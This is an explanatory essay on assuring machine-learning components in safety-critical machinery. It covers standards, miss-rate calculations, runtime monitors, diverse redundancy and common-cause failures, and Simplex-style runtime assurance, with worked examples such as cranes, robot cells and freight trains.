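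An insufficiency causes harm only under a triggering condition, a specific circumstance that sets off the hazardous behaviour. The crane network always recognises blurred outlines poorly, but this matters only when a person is present in fog. ISO acknowledges that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but it covers them in a separate standard because they need different measures.

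The standard divides scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples for the crane.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A worker in clear air, whom the network detects in tests | A worker in thick fog, whom the network misses in tests |
| Unknown | A worker with an umbrella, whom nobody has tested but the network would detect | A worker carrying a sheet of plywood, whom nobody has tested and the network would miss |

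According to ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the developer has to show that the function behaves safely in known scenarios and is unlikely enough to encounter an unknown, unsafe one. If a known scenario is hazardous, the developer can change the system, restrict the function or hand control to a person. The crane's owner could add a radar, ban lifting when visibility is below 30 metres, or let a signaller take over.

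Developers increasingly use simulation to search for unknown hazardous scenarios. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety* (2026) describes a program that turns descriptions such as "narrow passage" into simulated scenes. If a scene makes the navigation software break a safety limit, the program flags it and saves the file so that anyone can repeat the run. The scenario is then known, and the developer can deal with it. But such a search can only find conditions that the simulator represents, and a simulator with unrealistic fog would not reveal the crane's problem.

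Finding a triggering condition shows the developer where the network errs, but estimating how often it errs still takes a representative test.

ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles. It also excludes existing functions that have well-established and trusted methods of verification, such as airbags. By the same reasoning, a simple pressure trip would not need the standard. The 2022 edition is current but under review, according to BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022).

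### ISO/PAS 8800 and the AI life cycle

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts both car standards to components that contain AI. ISO 26262 still covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448 still covers functional insufficiencies. ISO/PAS 8800 adds a cause-and-effect model that developers use to trace an insufficiency to its source and derive safety requirements. If the crane network misses people in fog because its training set contained few foggy images, the new requirement applies to the dataset.

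Datasets have their own life cycle, from safety analysis and requirements through design, verification and validation to maintenance. After release, the developer collects field data and regularly re-evaluates the safety argument. A retrained model goes through validation and approval again.

ISO/PAS 8800 does not prescribe detailed product requirements because, ISO explains, the applications are too varied and the technology is changing too quickly. Each project therefore has to build its own assurance argument. Werling and colleagues criticise the document for assuming that somebody has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole car into error rates for the AI component. They say neither of the older standards explains how to do this for a car that drives itself without the driver watching.

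### A person detector for a robot cell

Machinery standards offer even less guidance on AI, so *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* borrows the life cycle from ISO/PAS 8800. The paper, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems (IKS) in Germany, uses the example of a robot arm in a production hall where workers and automated vehicles move freely. The arm must stop when a person comes near but can keep working when a vehicle passes, because hitting a vehicle would not endanger anyone.

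The team describes the operating conditions under three headings: the environment (such as light, airborne particles and temperature), the moving elements (people, vehicles and carried objects) and the scenery (such as backgrounds, shadows and places where someone could be hidden). Each entry has limits, such as a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. If the network proves sensitive to an unlisted condition during development, the team adds it to the list.

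This list determines the data requirements, because the team has to collect images for every entry. Three ceiling cameras record colour and depth from different angles, so a person hidden from one may be visible to another. The team looked for scenes in which common detectors struggle and collected more images of under-represented situations. They warn against accidental patterns in the data, because if all the good examples come from daytime and all the bad ones from the night, the network may learn to respond to the light.

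The tests revealed three groups of triggering conditions:

- Objects such as a carried box hide part of the person. The team relies on the extra cameras here.
- The person is in an unusual pose, such as crouching to tie a shoe. For this, the team added conventional motion detection, which uses no AI.
- The person looks unfamiliar, for example in a fire protection suit. The suggested remedy is more varied training data.

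Motion detection has a gap of its own, since a worker lying unconscious on the floor does not move.

The team set the acceptance threshold at Performance Level b from the machinery standard ISO 13849-1. They express it as fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is also the upper limit of the SIL 1 band. The network missed 1,897 of the 7,532 labelled people in the 2,520 test frames, or about 25%. The team deliberately included difficult scenes, so this is not the miss rate to expect in the hall.

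They propose to close the gap by combining nine consecutive frames. If the arm stops whenever the network detects the person in at least one of them, the probability of missing all nine is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. This is below 10⁻⁵, but it is a probability per entry into the cell, whereas the limit is a rate per hour. With ten entries an hour, the rate would be 4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, four times the limit.

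The calculation also requires the frames to be independent, as Kurzidem and colleagues state. But a worker tying a shoe stays crouched for much longer than nine frames. If 1 entry in 100 involves a crouching person whom the network cannot detect, the network will miss about 1% of entries, however many of these frames it combines.

Kurzidem and colleagues do not cover monitoring during use in their study. TR 5469, as published by the Bureau of Indian Standards, recommends collecting field data to check whether the system still meets its targets, and intervening if an assumption behind the safety claim no longer holds. The network's own log does not record the people it misses, so these data have to come from another source. For example, the system could save images for review whenever the motion detector registers movement but the network reports neither a person nor a vehicle.

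### Environmental limits for protective sensors

Fog and dust affected protective sensors long before the sensors were connected to neural networks. The product standard for devices such as light curtains, IEC 61496, covers certain technologies, typical indoor conditions and the detection of adult body parts. Newer sensors may use radar, work outdoors or classify objects. According to IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the draft of IEC 62998-1, general standards such as IEC 61508 do not give designers of these sensors enough guidance on detection in difficult conditions. Voting on the draft, which would replace a 2019 technical specification, closed on 1 May 2026.

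Under the draft, the manufacturer states a sensor's limits of use, and a failure to detect the object within those limits is a "loss of detection capability". The draft treats detection as part of systematic capability, the measure of confidence that a component is sufficiently protected against systematic failures. But for functions with frequent demands, it also limits the rate of dangerous losses of detection caused by environmental interference and sets minimum probabilities for correct decisions. A sensor may also output confidence information with its decision, which a controller could use to stop the crane as the fog thickens.

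A manufacturer can make these limits easier to meet by excluding thick fog from the conditions of use. The crane will still encounter fog, so the system needs to detect when the crane is operating outside those conditions.

### Input monitors and uncertainty estimates

Runtime monitors are supervisors that look for signs that a model's output is unreliable. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, divide them into three types:

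- An operating-conditions monitor checks whether the system is within its stated limits. For the crane, this could be a visibility meter.
- An unfamiliar-input monitor compares each new input with the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.
- A model-scope monitor looks for inputs on which this particular model is likely to fail, often by examining its internal values or its output.

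Dario and colleagues point out that an input's unfamiliarity only roughly predicts error. A network may detect a worker in a new type of helmet and still miss an ordinary worker in ordinary light.

A model can also estimate its own uncertainty. The simplest estimate is the confidence that a classifier attaches to its output, such as the 95% that the Chalmers gate requires. Developers can also train several networks separately and measure how much they disagree. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence, so these figures need careful calibration. In a well-calibrated model, about 90% of the outputs with a stated confidence of 90% are correct.

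An uncertainty wrapper is a separate component that estimates how reliable each of the model's decisions is, for use by an automatic system or a person. For the crane, it might look up the miss rate from tests in similar fog and light, and report 1% on a clear day but 20% in mist. A controller could then stop the crane when the rate exceeds a chosen limit. The estimate would be wrong in any condition the tests had not covered.

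In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) measured how much several such monitors miss. They tested the monitors with YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, on 2,693 photographs containing 10,777 people. They set each monitor to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone (a 5% false-alarm rate). They then counted how many people the detector found in the images each monitor accepted.

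Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of the people. Three standard unfamiliar-input monitors raised this only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. One of them compares the detector's internal values for a new image with stored values from the training images, and raises an alarm if the fifth-closest match is too far away. The team's own monitor, trained to predict missed people, raised the figure to 84.5%. It checks whether the detector's internal values agree with those of a general-purpose vision model.

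Even with this monitor, the detector missed 15.5% of the people in accepted images. In rain, snow and fog it missed 28.6%, compared with about 32% when it used the standard monitors. The scoring is strict and counts a person as missed if the detector's box fits badly, so a detector in a well-lit robot cell might do better. But the monitors for unfamiliar inputs made almost no difference on ordinary photographs, because most of the misses there were on images that the monitors did not flag as unusual.

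Many benchmarks fix the detection rate and measure the false alarm rate. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors for systems trained by reinforcement learning, fixes the detection rate at 95%. At this setting, a monitor that provides no information would raise an alarm on about 95% of normal inputs, and even a good monitor misses 1 anomaly in 20.

However, missing an object in a single frame is not always dangerous. In an example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracking software loses a stopped car ahead only after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. A monitor that stopped the vehicle after every miss would cause many unnecessary stops.

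### Choosing the trip threshold

A designer has to decide how much evidence of a person is enough to stop the machine. With a lower threshold, the system misses fewer people but causes more spurious trips.

Suppose the network in the robot cell gives every approaching object a score. Vehicles score 0 on average and people score 6, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The cell operates eight hours a day, 250 days a year, and each day people enter it 20 times and vehicles 500 times. The limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour then allows 0.02 missed people a year.

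| Stop if the score is above | Probability of missing a person | People missed per year | Probability of stopping for a vehicle | Spurious trips per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.00135 | 7 | 0.00135 | 0.7 |
| 2.5 | 0.00023 | 1.2 | 0.0062 | 3 |
| 2.0 | 0.000032 | 0.16 | 0.023 | 11 |
| 1.5 | 0.0000034 | 0.017 | 0.067 | 33 |

Only the lowest threshold meets the safety limit, and it stops the arm for a vehicle about once every 15 minutes. If the plant accepted at most five spurious trips a day, no threshold would meet both requirements, and the designer would need a better network or additional sensors.

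The bell curves also understate how many people the network will miss. If 1 person in 1,000 is so well hidden behind a box that their score looks like a vehicle's, the network will miss about five people a year at any of these thresholds. Lowering the threshold catches more people with borderline scores, but few of those whose scores look like a vehicle's.

Zimmermann and colleagues describe alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because so many are false, as a key challenge for monitors. The robot arm stops automatically, but staff who have to restart it 33 times a day have a reason to bypass the detector. The draft of IEC 62998-1 lists both bypassing and loss of the safety function as sources of additional risk. If staff bypassed the detector for 1% of working time, about 50 people a year would enter the cell unprotected, compared with the 0.017 a year whom the detector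 would miss at its lowest threshold.

Slowing the arm instead of stopping it makes false alarms less disruptive. Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT*, an article on the same person-detection system, describes three zones around the arm. The arm runs at full speed when a person is in the first zone, slows down when they are in the second and stops when they are in the third. A designer could also make the arm slow down whenever the network's output is uncertain, provided that it could still stop in time if the object turned out to be a person.

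### Systematic failures or a miss probability?

Suppose the hardware of a camera loop has a PFD of 0.005 and the network misses 15% of people. The hardware alone is in the SIL 2 band. With the misses included, the PFD is about 0.155, which is too high for SIL 1. Specialists disagree about whether the misses belong in this calculation.

Those who would leave performance limitations out can cite established practice with fault trees, diagrams that show how individual failures combine into a dangerous one. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) explains that recommended practice in aviation is to assign probabilities in these diagrams only to hardware failures.

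An average miss rate can also make a known defect look acceptable. If 1 worker in 100 wears a fire suit and the network never detects anyone wearing one, its miss rate is only 1%, but that worker is unprotected every day. A developer who searches for triggering conditions would find this problem and have to correct it.

Werling and colleagues argue that correcting errors one by one is not enough for perception, because intensive testing will always find more. They describe the methods behind BMW's first car that can drive itself without the driver watching, which it does in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The developers estimate error probabilities from data and use them to simulate the overall risk. In a simplified example, a sensor that misses k pedestrians in 1,000 representative encounters has an estimated miss probability of (k + 1) / 1,002, which is about 0.002 for one miss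 and about 0.001 even with no misses.

A driver can make up for many of the misses of a simpler assistance system. A shutdown loop is more like the BMW system, because the safety claim cannot depend on a person stepping in.

Pai puts misses into the fault tree but limits what the result can prove. The example is a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a no-entry sign. The safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in 2 × 10⁻⁴ of taxi operations. The network examines 12 images, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6. If the network misses each image independently with probability 0.1, the probability of seven or more misses is

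sum of C(12, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(12 − i) for i from 7 to 12 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁵

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This is within the target, so Pai sets 0.1 as the highest permitted miss rate per image.

Because consecutive images are not independent, Pai allows the calculation to set requirements but not to verify them. The restriction is needed because a network that misses one sign in ten in all 12 images, and detects every other sign in every image, also has a miss rate of 0.1 per image, yet it misses 10% of signs, 500 times the target. Verifying the target with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 whole encounters with signs without a miss.

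The PFD should include the miss probability, since otherwise a supplier could describe the camera loop above as SIL 2 even though it misses 15% of people. The miss probability also has to come from a representative test, which rules out the 25% figure from the robot cell.

Known triggering conditions must still be addressed when the probability is included. IEC's draft for protective sensors already partly combines the two approaches, treating detection as a matter of systematic capability but also limiting how often detection may fail. An assessor using both approaches could reject the network that never detects a fire suit, even if its average miss rate was low enough for the required SIL.

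## Using diverse channels to lower the failure rate

A flame camera that misses 1 fire in 100 alone reaches the maximum failure probability that SIL 2 allows for the whole shutdown function. It would take 30,000 test fires to show that a better network misses only 1 in 10,000, so a designer may prefer to install a second detector and let either one trip the plant. If each detector misses 1 fire in 100 and their misses are independent, the probability that both miss the same fire is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

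This multiplication is valid only if the two channels fail independently. They usually don't, even when they do the same job by different means (diverse redundancy), so the true combined failure rate can be close to that of a single channel.

### Common cause failures in hardware

The standards already correct for shared failures in hardware. Suppose that a designer fits two of the pressure transmitters described earlier, and either can trip the loop. Some failures disable both at once, for example if water enters a shared cable duct or one technician miscalibrates both. The beta-factor model in IEC 61508-6 treats a fixed fraction β of each transmitter's dangerous failures as common to both and the rest as independent. The PFD of the pair is then approximately

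PFD = ((1 − β) × λτ)² / 3 + β × λτ / 2

The first term covers two separate failures between proof tests. The second covers a single shared failure and has the same form as the formula for one transmitter. With λτ at 0.00876 and no shared failures, the PFD is 0.000026. With β at 5%, it rises to 0.00024, and shared failures account for about 90% of the total.

Engineers estimate β by scoring the design on factors such as channel separation, differences in technology and control of the environment. For sensors, the 2010 edition's scores give values between 1% and 10%. The draft third edition, which BSI and other national bodies received for voting in 2025, adds ways to estimate β for channels that share a circuit board or a complex chip.

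The method covers only hardware-related causes in both editions. Two flame cameras with separate cables, power supplies and processors could have a low β even if their networks miss the same fires. Most of what engineers know about that kind of shared failure comes from conventional software.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program separately and a voter compares the outputs. High costs confined it mostly to safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people are now experimenting with many versions again because language models have made them cheap to produce.

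Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

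Individually, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. But in 1,255 cases, at least two versions failed together. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been fewer than 130 such cases, a difference of about 100 standard deviations. Version 8, from Virginia, failed in 323 cases, and Version 20, from California, failed in all of them. Less than one shared failure would be expected if they failed independently.

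About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, several data points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and at least two programmers checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson attribute this mistake to a poor grasp of geometry, since the specification was clear.

They warn that their result may not extend to other applications. The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Their data also show that diversity can help. In 90 pairs of one Virginia version and one California version, both versions failed at least once. In 54 of these pairs, the two versions never failed on the same case. A second version can therefore remove all of the first one's observed failures or, as with versions 8 and 20, none of them. The designer of a particular system has to find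 out how often its versions fail together.

### Why separate development does not give independence

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain the effect by differences in difficulty between demands. Imagine all the programs that developers might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on demand x. If two teams work separately, each has a probability θ(x) of producing a program that fails on x, so both programs fail on it with a probability of θ(x)². Averaging over all demands, weighted by how often they occur, gives

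probability that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is the probability that both channels fail if their failures are independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between demands, and it is zero only if all demands are equally hard. Two teams working in isolation can therefore still produce programs that tend to fail on the same demands. The same reasoning applies to trained networks if θ(x) is the share of possible training runs whose network misses fire x.

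Take two flame networks that each miss 1% of fires. Suppose that 1% of fires are hard, perhaps because steam hides most of the flame, and that each network misses 90% of these. The hard fires account for 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 of each network's misses. The other 0.001 is spread over the easy fires, of which each network misses about 1 in 1,000. The probability that both miss is

0.01 × 0.9² + 0.99 × 0.001² ≈ 0.0081

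This is 0.81%, about 80 times the 0.01% that multiplication gives. The second network removes only a fifth of the misses. The beta factor, the share of one network's failures common to both, would be 81%, compared with at most 10% in the standard's scoring for sensors.

Adding more networks of the same kind helps little. Three networks would still all miss the same 0.73% of fires, and ten would all miss the same 0.35%. It would take 22 to reach 0.1%, the upper limit of SIL 3, and a spurious trip by any one of them would shut down the plant.

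The hardware formula includes a small version of the same effect. Each transmitter has an average failure probability of λτ/2, which gives (λτ)²/4 when squared, but the formula has (λτ)²/3. The difference, (λτ)²/12, is the variance of a probability that rises from zero to λτ between tests. A demand shortly before the next test is "hard" for both transmitters because both have had time to fail. For the transmitters, the variance adds a third to the product of the average failure probabilities, whereas for the two networks it is 80 times the product.

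### Making the channels find different demands hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both versions come from the same population of possible programs. Littlewood and Miller extended the model to channels that designers deliberately develop in different ways, so that each has its own difficulty function, θA or θB. Their result, as Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give it, is

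probability that both fail = PFD of A × PFD of B + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both channels. If the demands that are hard for one channel tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair performs better than an independent pair would.

Suppose that a heat sensor with its own trained model replaces the second flame camera. It also misses 1% of fires, nearly all from a hard 1%, but its hard fires may be different, such as small flames far from the sensor. The result depends on the overlap:

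| Share of the camera's hard fires that are also hard for the heat sensor | Fires that both miss |
|---|---|
| All | 0.81% |
| Half | 0.41% |
| One in 10 | 0.083% |
| One in 100 | 0.010% |
| None | 0.002% |

If the two channels failed independently, the overlap would be only 1 in 100. An overlap of 1 in 10 makes the pair eight times worse than it would be if the channels were independent, but still 12 times better than the camera alone. Forced diversity can therefore be well worth having even where nobody can justify a claim of independence.

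An assessor may be unsure whether a pair of channels fails no more often than it would if the channels failed independently. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, uses the assessor's confidence in this claim to bound the pair's PFD. The bound is easy to calculate if both channels' PFDs are known, because a pair can never fail more often than its better channel. Suppose each channel has a PFD of 0.01 and the assessor is 90% confident that the pair is no worse than independent. The pair's PFD is then at most 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01, or about 0.0011. The 10% doubt accounts for more than 90% of this bound and keeps the pair just outside SIL 3.

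### The diversity measures in TR 5469

Two networks trained on the same images and labels have the same gaps in their training, even if their architectures differ. For example, if few of the images show fires behind steam, both networks get little training on such fires. ISO/IEC TR 5469, however, describes a form of N-version programming in which developers train several networks independently so that they are "unlikely to produce erroneous results for the same test cases". It gives no error counts to support this, and in Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs that students wrote independently still failed on the same inputs more often than chance would predict.

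TR 5469 goes on to recommend combining redundancy with diversity and lists ways to make the channels differ. These vary a good deal in what they could do for two flame detectors:

| Difference between the channels | Shared failure it could prevent | Shared failure that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Development team | A mistake peculiar to one team | A misconception common among developers |
| Labelling rules | Both networks learn to ignore small flames | Misses of fires that neither dataset contains |
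| Problem formulation | Both fail when the flame itself is hidden, if one looks for smoke instead | Misses of fires with neither flame nor smoke in view |
| Training data | Both lack images of the same condition | Misses in conditions that are rare in every dataset |
| Processor hardware | A fault in one type of chip | Any miss by a network that is running correctly |
| Sensor | Steam blinds both | Both sensors have a blocked view |
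| AI technology | A weakness peculiar to one kind of model | Misses on images that contain too little information |

The most promising options listed in TR 5469 are different sensors and different problem formulations, because they change which fires are hard to detect. Using a different team or processor doesn't make a fire behind steam any easier to see. TR 5469 also lists repeated computation, in which a processor calculates the same result three times and takes a vote. This can correct a momentary hardware error, but a frozen network that misses a fire in one calculation will miss it in all three.

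TR 5469 suggests using simulations to demonstrate that redundant networks have no common cause failures. Simulations can reveal cases that all the networks miss, but they cannot show that no such cases exist.

A direct check is to show the second network the fires that the first one misses. An independent second network would miss about 1 in 100 of them, while the one in the example above would miss about 4 in 5. If it misses two of the first three, the assessor can reject independence. Confirming a benefit takes many more fires. To support a joint PFD of 0.001, the second network must miss fewer than 1 in 10 of the fires that the first one misses. Showing this at 95% confidence requires it to detect about 30 such fires without a failure, and it takes about 3,000 fires for the first network to miss 30. Testing the pair as a single system would also take about 3,000 fires.

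### Obstacle detection on freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) assesses a system that would stop driverless freight trains on open track at speeds up to 120 km/h. The system has three modules, each with two channels that have their own cameras and processors. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network. A module reports an obstacle if either channel does, and the train brakes if the modules disagree, so it continues only when all six channels report a clear track. The paper's calculation depends on the six channels being independent.

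The target is fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, the upper limit of SIL 3. Gleirscher and colleagues consider this strict enough because a collision with a freight train endangers fewer people than one with a passenger train. *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023), a longer report from the same project, adds that trains with dangerous goods would need a driver on board and that driverless high-speed passenger trains are infeasible for now.

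The main calculation has four steps:

1. Each channel misses an obstacle with probability 0.04. Published results suggest that neither type of channel currently gets below 0.02.
2. Both channels in a module miss it with probability 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016.
3. All three modules miss it with probability 0.0016³, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹.
4. Obstacles or degraded images occur twice a day, so the hazard rate is 2/24 × 4 × 10⁻⁹, or about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

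The result is almost 300 times better than the target. A single module would not meet the target, since its failure rate on these inputs would be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour (the study gives 6 × 10⁻⁵, which does not match the inputs). Gleirscher and colleagues also model sensor and voter faults but find that these have little effect, so nearly all of the improvement comes from multiplying miss rates.

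The study gives several arguments that the channels are independent. They share no hardware or communication links. Fog, snow and sandstorms affect every camera, but according to the study, at least one channel should recognise that its images are useless, which stops the train. Channels could also fail together because they evaluate images in a similar way. To check for this, a program marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's result, and a chi-squared test looks for a statistical relationship between the two sets of pixels. If there is one, the developers retrain or restructure the network.

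This test compares the pixels the channels rely on, but it should measure whether they miss the same obstacles. If a dark tree trunk lies across the rails at dusk, one channel may rely on the trunk's outline and the other on the interrupted line of the rails, yet both may miss the trunk because the light is poor. The test can also report a harmless dependence, since two good detectors should both rely on the pixels that show the obstacle.

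The test is also not sensitive enough. With two obstacles a day, the target allows all six channels to miss together about once in 800,000 obstacles, and finding no relationship in a sample cannot rule out such a rare event. The test also compares only the two channels within a module. The study assumes that the three modules are independent because their training and image recognition software differ, which is the assumption that failed for Knight and Leveson's programs. The argument about weather is stronger for dense fog than for drizzle or low sun, which can make obstacles harder to see without making the images look useless.

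The result changes considerably if even a few obstacles are hard for every channel. Suppose 1% of obstacles are hard and each channel misses half of them, while its overall miss rate stays at 0.04. The fraction of obstacles that all six channels miss is then 0.01 × 0.5⁶, or about 0.00016. The hazard rate becomes 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 130 times the target and slightly too high for SIL 1.

Measuring joint misses directly would avoid the independence assumption, but it would require about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss. A fleet of 1,000 trains would encounter that many in about three and a half years at the study's rate. Gleirscher and colleagues also suggest adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Neither depends on daylight, so either would probably help more with the tree trunk than another pair of cameras.

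The study acknowledges that the European railway standard EN 50129 accepts this kind of redundancy only against random hardware faults. It therefore proposes certifying the detector under ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that lets developers include a network's remaining errors in the failure model. This makes the calculation admissible, but the developer still has to justify its numbers.

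### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby describe a case in which probabilities can legitimately be multiplied. The idea came from the Sizewell B protection system. Its primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The hard-wired backup is simple enough that an assessor might reasonably believe it has no design faults.

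Let pA be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a demand. Let pB be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Since a perfect B never fails, the pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does, which gives

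PFD of the pair ≤ pA × pB

This product still holds when some demands are harder than others. A hard demand makes A more likely to fail, but whether B has a fault does not depend on the demand. B's PFD could not replace pB in the product, because B could also be more likely to fail on hard demands.

The assessor does not know pA and pB exactly, and doubts about one can affect the other. If A fails in a test because its developers misunderstood the requirements, the developers of B may have made the same mistake. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a third number, C, the probability that a shared fault defeats both channels. With PA and PB as the assessor's estimates, the bound becomes

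PFD of the pair ≤ C + PA × PB

In the example, C is 10⁻⁵, PA is 10⁻³ and PB is 10⁻², which gives 2 × 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends claiming a common cause probability no lower than 10⁻⁵, so under that guidance even an excellent pair of channels cannot get below 10⁻⁵.

Before using the formula, an assessor has to accept four things:

- The tests behind PA match real operation, and their pass or fail verdicts are correct.
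- Analysis, proof and failure-free testing justify PB. Littlewood and Rushby consider values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible but concede that nobody has experience of estimating them. A single failure during the assessment destroys the claim, and the developer has to replace the channel.
- B is perfect with respect to what safety actually requires. A valid proof against a mistaken specification is not enough.
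- C covers everything the channels share, including sensors, coordinating logic and interpretation of the requirements.

Engineers can easily overlook a shared fault, as a 2005 incident shows. Two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped for lack of fuel although other tanks held plenty. The aircraft had two computers to control fuel transfer, and the one that appeared healthier was in charge, but it could not send commands to the pumps. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Both safeguards depended on the same flawed rule for judging whether a control computer was healthy.

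Littlewood and Rushby also quote the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts" for assessors who cannot treat their two estimates as independent. An assessor who is 95% confident that pA is below 0.01 and 90% confident that pB is below 0.01 can be 85% confident that the pair's PFD is below 0.0001. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

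A learned model is well suited to be channel A. Suppose channel A is a network that detects runaway reactions and channel B is a conventional pressure trip. If the assessor's values are 0.01 for PA, 0.01 for PB and 10⁻⁵ for C, the bound on the pair's PFD is 0.00011, before adding hardware failures. Supporting a PFD of 0.01 for the network takes about 300 demands without a failure, while testing the pair directly to 0.00011 would take about 27,000. A small network that a computer has checked on every possible input could also serve as channel B, if the specification is right.

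Either channel can trip the plant by mistake, so the pair has the spurious trips of both. Littlewood and Rushby argue that channel B should add few, because it is probably perfect and a perfect channel would not trip without a demand.

The more serious restriction is that B has to handle every demand covered by the claim. A pressure trip can do this if high pressure always gives enough warning of a runaway reaction. A simple heat switch cannot back up a camera that has to raise the alarm within two seconds of a small flame, because the switch would respond too late. The switch would therefore be certain to be imperfect, so PB would be 1 and the formula would give no credit for it. In the robot cell described earlier, a pressure-sensitive floor mat could detect every person who approaches the arm, but it would also stop the arm for every passing vehicle, which the plant installed the network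 to avoid.

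## Keeping a conventional safety function in charge

The pressure trip that backs up the reaction network in the last example suggests a simpler plan, which is to make no safety claim for the network. The network can run the process or order extra shutdowns, while a conventionally certified function keeps final authority. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting a learned controller's authority rather than making the controller fully verifiable.

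If a conventional safety function stays in charge, nobody has to prove the learned model's miss rate, and retraining the model does not invalidate the safety evidence. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that engineers need not repeat the safety verification when the main controller changes. Much still depends on how the designer connects the model to the conventional function, and on whether that function can sense the hazard.

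### Switching to a simple backup

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with two programs that sort lists. Engineers can prove that the slow program is correct, but the fast one is too complicated to prove. A small verified program lets the fast one rearrange the items, without adding, changing or deleting any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

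Commands to physical equipment are harder to check, because it may be impossible to tell whether a single command to a motor is the right one. A Simplex monitor only has to check whether a simple backup controller could still keep the equipment safe after the command. If not, the monitor rejects the command. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is new and complex, while its backup uses Boeing 747 control laws with over 25 years of service. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions that the backup can handle.

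The standards body ASTM has turned the idea into a standard, written mainly for unmanned aircraft. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269, applies to any "complex function" that has not gone through normal aviation assurance, such as a neural network. It works as follows:

1. An input manager checks incoming data for impossible or inconsistent values.
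2. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with a trigger threshold, which lies inside the limits that the aircraft must never cross.
3. If the aircraft crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function, such as a climb.
4. A switch makes the recovery function the only source of commands.
5. The monitor may return control once the complex function behaves acceptably again.

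The margin between the threshold and the limits has to allow for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

The complex function can also be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9g, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path, so it works the same way whether a person or software is flying.

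Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain in *ASTM F3269* that the monitor and recovery function need the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed, but have the advantage of being simpler than that function. The aircraft may operate only where some monitor can detect trouble and some recovery function can deal with it. The designer has to close any gap in this coverage or forbid operation there.

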